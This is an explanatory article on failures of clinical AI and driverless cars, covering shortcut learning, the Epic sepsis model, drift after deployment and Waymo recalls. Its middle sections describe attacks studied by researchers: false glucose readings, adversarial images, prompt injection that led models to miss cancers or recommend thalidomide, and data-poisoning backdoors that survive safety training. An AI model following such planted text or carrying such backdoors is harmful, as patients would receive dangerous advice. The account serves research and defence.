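The failure may also sustain itself. Doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of 74% of circulatory alarms, compared with 60% of randomly chosen periods. If the alarms prompt some of these tests, an old result that lowers the score can prevent both the alarm and the new test that would correct the score. Noori and colleagues caution that the doctors and the model may have noticed the same deterioration independently.

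### Shortcut learning

BEACON's use of the time since the last test is shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that is correlated with the disease in the training data but is not part of the disease. The standard example is a marker that a hospital's equipment prints on its X-rays.

Suppose that half the training images come from a hospital where 30% of patients have pneumonia, and half from one where 2% do. A model that reads only the hospital's marker on each image would have an AUC of 0.76 on the combined images. Its AUC within either hospital would be 0.5, because every image there has the same marker. Testing on more images from the same two hospitals would not reveal the problem unless someone calculated the AUC for each hospital separately.

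Zech and colleagues studied a pneumonia model that had learned features of the hospital instead of the disease (cited in Kopanitsa, 2026, *Validation is not enough*). The model did well in internal tests, but its performance differed widely between hospitals.

When a model relies on a shortcut in patient records, the shortcut is often a sign that a doctor already suspects the illness. For example, a model that uses antibiotic orders to predict sepsis can achieve a good AUC by identifying patients whom doctors are already treating, but it is then least useful for the patients doctors have missed. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) recommends that hospitals check before deployment whether the conditions that produced a model's performance still hold when the model is most needed.

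### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best-known example is a sepsis model that Epic Systems, a maker of hospital record software, released in 2018. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Like the lactate example, it was a logistic regression with fixed weights, but it had many more inputs, including antibiotics.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of inpatients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first local COVID-19 case to 21% three weeks after. The number of alerts rose by only 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although people often say it doubled. The share rose faster than the number because there were 35% fewer inpatients.

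Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, but that cannot explain the whole rise. Even if none of the patients who left had alerts, the share would have reached only 14%. The rest of the rise came from extra alerts. The researchers did not measure accuracy, so some of these may have been correct. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

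In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 pre-pandemic hospitalisations at Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 (some later accounts give 0.73 as the lower end). The model raised alerts for 18% of patients and caught 33% of those with sepsis. Alerts for a random 18% of patients would have caught about 18% of those with sepsis.

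Results elsewhere varied, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives a similar average, with a pooled AUC of 0.65. The model also seems to have depended on doctors' suspicions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before they received treatment.

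Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. At a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of patients with an alert had sepsis.

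The new version is clearly better, but it still needs local testing. The score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so using Emory's threshold at Michigan would miss many more patients. It also gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, and 10% to 30% of sepsis cases began in that period. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

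It is less clear how much the new version still relies on doctors' suspicions. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that its AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when they measured performance up to the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a much larger drop at Mass General Brigham, from 0.89 to 0.75, when they kept only predictions from before the first lactate order. This restriction improved the model's precision, which suggests that it also changed the mix of patients, so the two results may not be comparable.

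### How much performance do models lose after deployment?

Kopanitsa followed four systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and nobody retrained the systems or changed their alarm thresholds. Each cell in the table gives the values at validation, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| System | What it predicts | AUC | Calibration slope |
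|---|---|---|---|
| A | Transfer to intensive care within 24 hours | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B | Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C | A diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D | A bad outcome within 30 days, from CT or MR scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that the predicted risks are spread correctly. With a slope below 1, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. If Kopanitsa estimated the slope and its intercept together, a prediction of 80% from System A came to correspond to an actual risk of about 65%. In Systems A and B, this error was already substantial in the first six months, when the AUC had barely changed, so a hospital that tracked only the AUC would have noticed the error late.

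Missing and late data were much more closely associated with loss of calibration than changes in the patients were. On a standardised scale, the association with the calibration slope was between −0.21 and −0.42 for missing inputs, and no stronger than −0.06 for patient demographics. Each system had about two years of monthly data, so two trends could coincide without one causing the other, and Kopanitsa treats these results as associations. The results also cover only systems that hospitals had not retrained.

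Model performance does not always decline. Dutta and colleagues detected no decline in the second Epic model, but they followed it for less than six months, and three of Kopanitsa's four systems lost only 0.01 of AUC in that time. An often-cited study by Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* points out that the combinations came from several fields, so the 91% does not estimate how many pathology tools will degrade.

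### Was the model ever that good?

Some apparent losses in performance may reflect an original test that was too easy rather than a change in patients, sensors or records. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* notes that developers' datasets may contain an unusually high share of obvious disease or of images taken under ideal conditions. A model tested on such images would do worse in an ordinary clinic from its first day of use.

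This objection seems largely right about the first Epic model. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* traces the gap to how Epic defined the outcome. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan researchers used clinical criteria and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Most of the gap therefore probably already existed when Epic published its figures.

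The choice of sepsis definition can change a model's measured performance as much as years of drift. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions for the same patients against three standard definitions and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. The AUC could therefore fall from 0.94 to 0.85 between two studies even if neither the model nor the patients had changed.

To separate the two explanations, a study needs to keep the model and the outcome definition fixed and measure performance repeatedly at the same site. It should also rescore the original validation data using the same definition. If the AUC is already low on that data, the original test overestimated performance. If the AUC starts high and falls over time, something has changed.

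Kopanitsa's design comes close to this, using the same systems and outcome labels throughout. System D's AUC fell by 0.03 between validation and the first six months, which an easy validation set could explain. It fell by another 0.04 afterwards, which is much harder to explain that way. BEACON, by contrast, may have had its problem with old lactate results from the start, since the tests before deployment excluded the relevant cases.

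Few hospitals could make this comparison for their own tools. *From Algorithm to Bedside* reports that most clinical AI tools are not systematically re-evaluated after deployment.

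## How can falsified data make a medical device decide wrongly?

By falsifying the data a model receives, an attacker can deliberately cause the same kinds of error that a new analyser or a new group of patients can cause by accident. This section starts with insulin dosing because the effect of one false number is easy to calculate.

Many people with diabetes correct a high glucose reading with a fixed formula:

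$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{reading} - \text{target}}{\text{correction factor}}$$

Suppose the target glucose level is 110 mg/dL and one unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL. At a true level of 120, the dose is 0.2 units. If someone changes the reading to 250, the dose becomes 2.8 units. By the same arithmetic, that dose would lower the patient's glucose by 140 mg/dL, more than the true level of 120. In practice the liver releases stored glucose and the patient may feel shaky and eat, but the dose could still cause severe hypoglycaemia.

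If a patient's correction factor is right, the extra insulin lowers their glucose by as much as the reading was inflated, here 130 mg/dL. Patients who are more sensitive to insulin get fewer extra units, but each unit lowers their glucose more. A rule that blocks insulin at low readings doesn't help, because the false reading is high.

This formula contains no learned model. Apps with a learned model typically use it to predict glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead from recent readings, meals and insulin doses, and then base their advice on the prediction. In those apps, the false reading passes through the model before it affects the dose.

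### Why plausible readings are hard to spot

A limit on the glucose level would stop a reading of 3,000 mg/dL but not one of 250, which is ordinary in diabetes. The rate of change is more informative. Continuous glucose monitors usually report every five minutes, so a jump from 120 to 250 between readings would be 26 mg/dL a minute, much faster than glucose normally changes. But an attacker who raises the reported value by 10 mg/dL at each reading reaches 250 in 65 minutes, at 2 mg/dL a minute, which is an ordinary rise after a meal.

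Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024), in *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, point out that an attacker benefits from reading other data, even without being able to change it. Someone who can see the meal log on a patient's phone can time a false rise in glucose readings to follow lunch. Security reviewers who rate each device separately would consider the phone's weakness minor because it only exposes data, and would miss how it helps an attacker exploit a weakness in the meter.

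Patients also differ so much that a reading that would be strange for one can be normal for another. A clinician who has just met the patient has no history to compare the reading with, and a patient at home may have nobody to ask. A finger-prick test would reveal that the reading is false, but only if the patient has a reason to do one.

### A simulated attack on a glucose model

Elnawawy and colleagues tested this kind of attack on stored data from six people with type 1 diabetes. The commercial app they had in mind uses a confidential algorithm, so they attacked a published neural network that predicts glucose. They assumed the attacker could change the continuous glucose monitor's readings on their way to the phone and read the patient's other data, but could not see inside the model or alter finger-prick results.

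A search program then looked for false readings that would make the model predict high glucose when the true level was normal or low. The false readings could range from 125 to 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and from 180 to 499 mg/dL after a meal. The lower limits are the thresholds for high glucose, and 499 was the highest level in the dataset.

| True level | Patient's state | Lowest success rate for any patient | Highest success rate for any patient |
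|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fasting | 67.4% | 100% |
| Normal | After a meal | 44.2% | 97.9% |
| Low | Fasting | 72.4% | 100% |
| Low | After a meal | 28.0% | 100% |

These high rates are only limited evidence of a weakness in machine learning, because every false reading was already above the threshold that the prediction had to cross. A trivial predictor that repeated the latest reading would have failed every time the attacker changed that reading. The network's prediction sometimes stayed below the threshold, perhaps because the network also used older readings and other data. Elnawawy and colleagues suggest that a richer history made some patients' models harder to fool, but they did not test this.

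The study also describes limits only on the level of each reading, not on how fast the readings could change. A device that checked the rate of change might have caught some of these attacks. The experiment went no further than predicting glucose levels, so the fatal overdose that the researchers warn about is an inference, not an observed result.

### The review of 15 devices

Mitra and colleagues examined 15 authorised devices that use learned models and judged 11 of them vulnerable to false data injection. The possible consequences ranged from loss of vision to death. Besides glucose apps, the 15 devices include products that analyse heart rhythms, retinal photographs and tissue samples.

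The researchers identified each device's type of model, looked for published attacks on models of that type, and searched for known security flaws in equipment that could connect to the device. They did not attack any of the 15 devices. A match shows a possible route for an attack. Elnawawy and colleagues, who used the same method on 20 devices, say that finding a published attack does not establish that a particular product is vulnerable.

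The first step involved a lot of guesswork, with Mitra and colleagues marking the algorithm as a best guess for seven of the 15 devices. The two papers share several authors but differ on the algorithms in some of the same products. The 2024 paper lists two kinds of neural network for d-Nav, where the later paper lists reinforcement learning. For the diabetes app BlueStar, the 2024 paper lists a neural network for images, and the later one lists a method based on decision trees. The figure of 11 out of 15 is therefore best read as a count of devices that deserve a proper test.

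The review is also less relevant to automated insulin delivery than its emphasis on glucose might suggest. In automated systems, a false reading could lead to a dose without anyone intervening, but the systems then on sale did not use machine learning, though Mitra and colleagues expect future ones to. A conventional control algorithm would also act on a false reading and put the patient in danger, but this would not be a failure of a learned model.

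### Altered images and heart traces

Research on medical adversarial examples goes back to at least 2018, when Finlayson and colleagues published a paper on attacks against medical deep learning systems. They followed it with an article in *Science* in 2019. These attacks work on the same principle as attacks on ordinary images. The attacker needs to change the file after the scanner makes it and before the model reads it.

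In 2020, Chen and colleagues generated altered electrocardiogram (ECG) traces to mislead a system that classifies abnormal heart rhythms. A trace is harder to alter unnoticed than a photograph because it is a single line whose normal shape cardiologists know well, and changing each point independently would make it visibly jagged. The attacker therefore has to keep the changes smooth.

The same year, Byra and colleagues modified how ultrasound images are reconstructed from the raw signal to attack models that detect fatty liver. A hospital does nearly the same thing by accident when it changes its scanner settings, and an investigator might well mistake one for the other.

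More recent work covers models that accept both images and text. *When Background Matters* (2026) shows examples from several such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which the attack changes key clinical details in the answer but leaves the type of scan correct. A reader might miss a wrong finding that is fluently described, but would probably notice if a mammogram were called a brain scan. The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, so they do not show how often the attack works.

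### Hidden instructions and false labels

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and replies in text. It processes the user's question together with any words in the image, and it cannot reliably separate the instructions and claims it should use from those it should ignore. Prompt injection exploits this by adding text that changes the model's answer. The attacker doesn't need access to the model or any mathematics.

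*Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on images from 18 patients with confirmed cancer. The images came from six sources, including CT, ultrasound and microscope slides. The researchers asked the models to describe each image, and added an instruction, either in the request or in an image, to report that the organ looked healthy. Across 594 attacks, the share of cancers that the models missed rose sharply.

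| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Some of the instructions were in tiny or faint lettering that a person could easily overlook, yet against GPT-4o and Reka Core they worked about as well as large, clear text. Faint text was much less effective against the two Claude models, possibly because they could not read it. Even with no attacker involved (first column), these general-purpose models missed between a sixth and two-fifths of obvious cancers, so a hospital would already have had good reason not to rely on them.

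Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on video rather than single images in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*. They used 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies, and asked eight kinds of question, such as whether a clip shows bleeding or a needle left in the abdomen. For the visual attack, they added a small caption that imitated another detection system's output and gave the wrong answer. For the text attack, they put a false statement into the question. The table gives the share of correct answers.

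| Model | No attack | Caption in first frame only | Caption in every frame | False statement in the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 71% | 50% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 61% | 22% | 26% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 44% | 24% | 21% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 39% | 16% | 21% |

A caption in just one of roughly 750 frames lowered every model's accuracy. In a further test on ten clips without bleeding, Qwen's accuracy fell from 70% to 3% when a caption falsely indicated bleeding. If the caption had only confused Qwen, its accuracy would have been near 50%, so it must have been following the caption.

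This attack is closer to false data injection than the name "prompt injection" implies. The captions contained false evidence that appeared to come from another instrument, rather than instructions to the models. In an operating theatre, a caption from a working instrument would be worth believing, but the models failed by relying on the false captions over what the video showed.

The effect in a real operation is less clear. Zhang and colleagues argue that surgeons could not be relied on to notice the attack, because the false text can resemble a routine equipment readout. In their bleeding test, a caption resembling a readout misled GPT-o4-mini-high as often as the obvious one did, but it had little effect on the two Gemini models. If the attacker altered the video between the camera and the model, the surgeon's screen might not show the caption, but it would still show the bleeding. The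 danger is greatest for things the surgeon has stopped looking for, such as a sponge that the system has reported as removed.

The same weakness affects models that work only with text. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, secretly added text to simulated patients' messages, including invented guidelines and summaries of nonexistent research. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of 108 attacked conversations, compared with 4 of 108 without an attack. The unsafe advice persisted two turns later in 75 of the attacked conversations.

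Those were small, cheap models, so the researchers also tried to make three leading ones recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in four. Five attempts each in one scenario are too few to rank the models, but they show that leading models of October 2025 were also vulnerable. Advice chatbots are not regulated devices, but a language model inside a hospital's record system could receive similar text in an imported letter or note.

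### Data poisoning

An attacker could also poison the training data of a glucose model, and some of these models learn from a single patient's readings. In the simulated attack above, each patient's training data held about 10,000 readings, taken every five minutes over five weeks. If such a model retrained on five weeks of its own records, one week of false readings would make up a fifth of them. Elnawawy and colleagues did not test this, and they consider attacks during use easier because those attacks need fewer false inputs.

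Abtahi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* that training a model on more patients does not dilute the effect of a few false records. From 41 security studies, they conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned examples can plant a backdoor in a model whatever the size of its training set, typically with a success rate of at least 60%. For scale, 250 examples would be 0.025% of a set of a million images.

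If only the poisoned images contain the backdoor's trigger, such as a small mark, the model learns nothing about the trigger from the clean images, however many there are.

The experiments behind these numbers mostly used standard collections of everyday images or general text, with some medical images. The application to hospitals rests on argument. Abtahi and colleagues describe their eight scenarios as projections and "not documented incidents". They rate their confidence as low for three and medium for the rest. Their estimate that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to detect poisoning is also a judgement.

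One of their examples seems to go beyond what the experiments support. An insider adds about 250 false images to a dataset of a million, and the model starts to miss early lung cancers in certain demographic groups. The trigger in this case is a type of patient, and the clean data contain many such patients with correct labels. If a tenth of the images came from the target group and 1% of those showed cancer, the model would learn from 1,000 correctly labelled cancers as well as the 250 false images. The false images might still do some damage, but the attacker would probably need more of them as the dataset grew.

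In the most unusual scenario, an attacker corrupts a hospital's training data without breaking into its systems. Over 12 to 18 months, the attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics and describe scripted symptoms. AI note-taking software accurately records what they say, and the hospital later trains its models on the notes. Abtahi and colleagues estimate the cost at $20,000 to $200,000, but they have low confidence in the scenario and know of no precedent for it.

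The medical evidence is more direct for language models. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful responses rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard tests did not change. In a training set of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 0.001% is still a million tokens.

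The unchanged scores are the more worrying result, because a hospital that chose its model by test scores would not notice the poisoning. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a viewpoint paper with no new experiments, that a hospital also cannot count on the usual safety training to repair a compromised model it has downloaded. They cite research by the AI company Anthropic in which backdoors survived such training.

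### Has anyone done it, and would they?

None of these works documents a confirmed attack on a clinical model in use. Elnawawy and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody had reported a real attack on a glucose management system, and Zhang and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that there was little evidence of how common prompt injection is in practice. The lack of documented attacks, both in these works and in the adverse event reports, is only weak evidence that attacks don't happen, so the disagreement is mostly about whether attackers have the motive and opportunity.

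People who expect attacks point to several possible motives. A clinic might alter scans so that an insurer's model approves a procedure, and criminals might threaten to corrupt a hospital's results unless it pays. Clusmann and colleagues also list malicious insiders and political actors engaged in cyber warfare as possible attackers. Abtahi and colleagues suggest that a drug company might try to steer prescriptions, or that an insurer might try to reduce its payouts.

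Mitra and colleagues cite an FBI notice that about 53% of connected devices in hospitals have known critical vulnerabilities, and a study that found 993 vulnerabilities in 966 medical products, 160 of them with publicly available methods of attack. These figures show that attackers can often get into devices, but not that they could then reach the data a model uses.

A sceptic could reply that an attacker with this kind of access has simpler options, which require no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who can alter a scan in the hospital's archive may also be able to change the written report, delete the scan or encrypt the whole archive for ransom. An insider who adds false images to a training set might wait months for the hospital to retrain its model, but could falsify a patient's record immediately.

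This argument seems right for most extortion and sabotage, where the attacker wants a quick and visible effect. It is less convincing for fraud, because a clinic that alters its own scans already has access to them and wants to change the insurer's model's output without a human reviewer noticing. It is also less convincing for an attack on one person's glucose readings, because the victim injects the insulin overdose and the event looks like a sensor fault.

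Prompt injection further weakens the sceptical case because it requires little skill or access. Clusmann and colleagues point out that hospitals routinely receive images from outside clinics, sometimes on unprotected discs, so an image could already contain hidden text when it arrives. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) argues that prompt injection is often a more pressing risk than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act on their own. This risk depends on hospitals using such models for clinical work, and none of the four models that Zhang and colleagues tested is approved for clinical use.

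## Why do driverless vehicles misjudge floods, school buses and other unusual scenes?

Driverless vehicles have failed on flooded roads, beside stopped school buses and in construction zones, even when no one was attacking them. Most of the public cases involve Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, partly because its fleet is much larger than its competitors'. The number of cases is therefore not evidence that its cars are worse.

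Driving software typically detects objects and surfaces in the sensor data, then identifies them and predicts how they will move, and then chooses what the car should do. In a perception failure, the software does not detect the hazard. In a classification failure, it detects the hazard but mistakes it for something else or predicts its behaviour wrongly. In a decision failure, it identifies the hazard correctly but still chooses a dangerous action.

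A car that drives into a flood may have detected no water, mistaken deep water for a puddle, or recognized deep water and kept driving. These failures can look the same to a bystander, but they need different repairs. A better sensor, for example, will not help a car that already detects the water. It is also often unclear how much a learned model contributed to the failure. Perception and prediction normally rely on learned models, but in its recall reports on floods and school buses, Waymo does not identify which parts of its software are learned.

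### Hazards the software does not recognise

Poor visibility is the simplest cause of a perception failure. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry into about 2.4 million Teslas with "Full Self-Driving" software after four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. The software relies mainly on cameras, and a camera facing a low sun may barely capture a person on the road. A human driver must supervise the system, but the same glare can dazzle the driver.

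Driverless cars can also fail to recognise signs in good light. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) describes more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona from early April 2026, in which Waymo cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into freeway construction zones. Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June. "Did not recognise" could mean that the software missed the signs completely or that it detected them but misread their meaning.

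### The San Antonio floods

Waymo's flood recall is the best-documented case of a car that detected a hazard and drove on. On the night of 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio, Texas, and the water swept it into Salado Creek. GovTech's *Waymo San Antonio Service Pause May Be Its Longest to Date* reports that high water had caught another Waymo car in San Antonio about two weeks earlier, and that cars with passengers had become stuck in floods in Phoenix, including during a storm the previous September. Nobody was hurt in Phoenix or in the creek incident.

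Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because they tended to slow but not stop for potentially impassable flood water on higher-speed roads, according to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). In the incident the company described, the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" on a road with a 40 mph limit and proceeded at reduced speed. Waymo owns all the recalled vehicles, so the recall meant changing how they operated.

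This looks like a decision failure, but the word "potentially" leaves some doubt. Suppose the software estimates a probability $p$ that the water is too deep to cross. If driving into deep water has a cost $D$ and stopping has a cost $S$, the software should stop when

$$p \times D > S, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{S}{D}.$$

Stopping is more dangerous on a fast road, because another vehicle may hit the stationary car from behind. If $D$ is 100, and $S$ is 1 on a slow street and 10 on a fast road, the car should stop when the probability reaches 1% on the slow street and 10% on the fast road. At an estimate of 5%, the car would stop on the slow street but continue on the fast road.

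Waymo has not published its actual rule, and it left the cause field blank in its filing. If the software works roughly this way, it could have failed in two ways. The 5% estimate may have been much too low for a road that was plainly under water, which would be a classification failure. Or the estimate may have been reasonable, and the software may have misjudged how bad each outcome would be, for instance by treating a flood as little worse than an emergency stop.

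On the day of the accident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy by narrowing its cars' operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars off fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. These limits make a car less likely to encounter a flood, but they do not change how it responds to one.

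A month later, on 20 May, another empty Waymo car drove onto a flooded road. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) describes footage from Atlanta of a car in water almost up to its headlights. TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that Waymo halted service in five cities, while Semafor reports six. Neither account gives the road's speed limit, so this may not have been the exact defect covered by the recall. Even so, the limits on weather and maps had not kept every car out of deep water.

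It is unclear whether Waymo has finished the permanent remedy. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that Waymo was still developing the remedy and required an amended report describing it. Waymo resumed service in San Antonio in September. According to CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026), it had adjusted its alerts to react faster to heavy rain and updated the software to detect floodwater better and change route. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) also mentions updates for detecting floodwater. Neither outlet identifies these changes as the recall's final remedy.

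The car had detected the water, so better detection is a slightly odd answer to the accident. It makes sense if the car underestimated the depth or danger. If the problem was the decision rule, the important change is to how the car responds, and Waymo has released little detail about that change.

Heavy rain in San Francisco put the updates to a difficult test on 18 November 2026. One Waymo car temporarily blocked a flooded intersection and another sat disabled on a flooded stretch of road (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*). It is unclear from these accounts whether the cars drove into deep water or stopped on reaching it. Waymo suspended service that day and paused it again on 23 November, before the next storms arrived. The company explained that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads" (L.A. Times, *Waymo pauses service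 ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). That is sensible, but it suggests that Waymo does not yet rely on the software alone to deal with floods.

### The school-bus recall

In Texas, drivers must stop and stay stopped for a school bus that shows its visual stop signals. These are flashing red lights and a stop arm, a sign that swings out from the side of the bus. In September 2025, an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped bus. On 17 October, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 2,000 vehicles (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

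According to NHTSA's later request for information, the car came out of a side street on the right of the bus, crossed in front of it near children who were getting off, turned left around it and passed the stop arm on the other side.

More cases soon emerged, including 19 documented by the school district in Austin, Texas. In one, a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Tanya Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask Waymo whether it had complied and whether it planned a recall.

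Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software has a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In some cases, a car had stopped or was stopping for a school bus when the software calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved it on to clear the path.

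The feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars detected the bus, but the software wrongly predicted that the bus needed to get past, which was a classification failure. A decision failure followed, because the rule about clearing the way took priority over the rule about staying stopped. Correcting either failure might have kept the car still.

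Between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall, Waymo installed new software in all affected cars that no longer prioritised clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the earlier behaviour, but no collisions. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told KSAT that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect.

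This fault may not explain every case. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports six incidents with Atlanta school buses "since May", but Waymo dates the first known event caused by the fault to 22 September. Any earlier incident must have had a different cause.

### After the school-bus fix

On 12 January 2026, almost two months after the fix, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents independently of NHTSA, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's software sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the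 cars. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

The car had stopped correctly, so the fault Waymo described in its recall probably wasn't involved. This time a person made the classification error, and the software acted on it. A software update that changes the priority of two driving rules can't prevent this kind of failure.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), based on the regulator's filing, reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. The total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according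 to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

A recall query is a set of questions, not a finding that the fix failed, although it can lead to a demand for another recall. The fact that most incidents came after the fix is also weaker evidence of failure than it seems, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the fix was complete, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next ten months of school, most would have come after the fix, yet the rate would have fallen from 10 a month to 3. Without the total number of incidents and their dates, nobody outside NHTSA and Waymo can tell whether the rate fell.

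Waymo's statement that it went about seven months without a citation is encouraging but leaves similar doubts, because incidents can occur without citations. Someone has to record the incident and decide to issue a ticket, and the first event that Waymo traced to the fault led to no citation. Schools are also closed for much of the summer, when fewer school buses run.

### Why rare scenes resist repair

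Engineers have few examples of rare events to learn from and few chances to check a repair. Waymo's 12 citations came between 25 September and 14 November 2025, when its cars were driving about 2 million miles a week, or roughly one citation per 1.2 million miles. If the rate had stayed the same after a repair, the fleet would average three citations in the next 3.6 million miles, and the chance of none would be $e^{-3}$, or 5%. The fleet would drive that far in just under two weeks, so going that long without a citation would be fairly good evidence of some improvement, provided that schools were open and the police and school districts kept issuing tickets at the same rate.

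Floods are much harder to test. If a car drove into deep water once in 50 million miles, the same check would take 150 million miles, or about a year and a half at that pace. Miles on dry roads would add almost no evidence, since the repair matters only in floods. A company can stage floods on a test track or simulate them, but it must then guess which details of a real flood matter.

Each type of scene also has many variants. A car can approach a school bus from ahead, behind or a side street. The road may have two lanes or six, the lights may have only just started flashing, and other drivers may be passing. Five such features with four possible values each give $4^5 = 1{,}024$ combinations. Engineers start with the combinations that have already caused problems, so a fix may work in every known case and still fail in a slightly different one.

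Waymo's record with roadworks is consistent with this. After the ramp-closure incidents, it restricted freeway driving, updated the software and resumed freeway service in the summer. In November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred its cars from the state's freeways, citing three that had entered closed construction zones in Burlingame and one that had tried to get around a highway patrol car that was slowing traffic. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the company then filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person is directing traffic. Waymo has updated the software for the junction problem, following a collision involving an officer, and is still working on the closed-lane problem. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the summer update failed on the scenes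 it was meant to handle or the cars had met new kinds of scenes.

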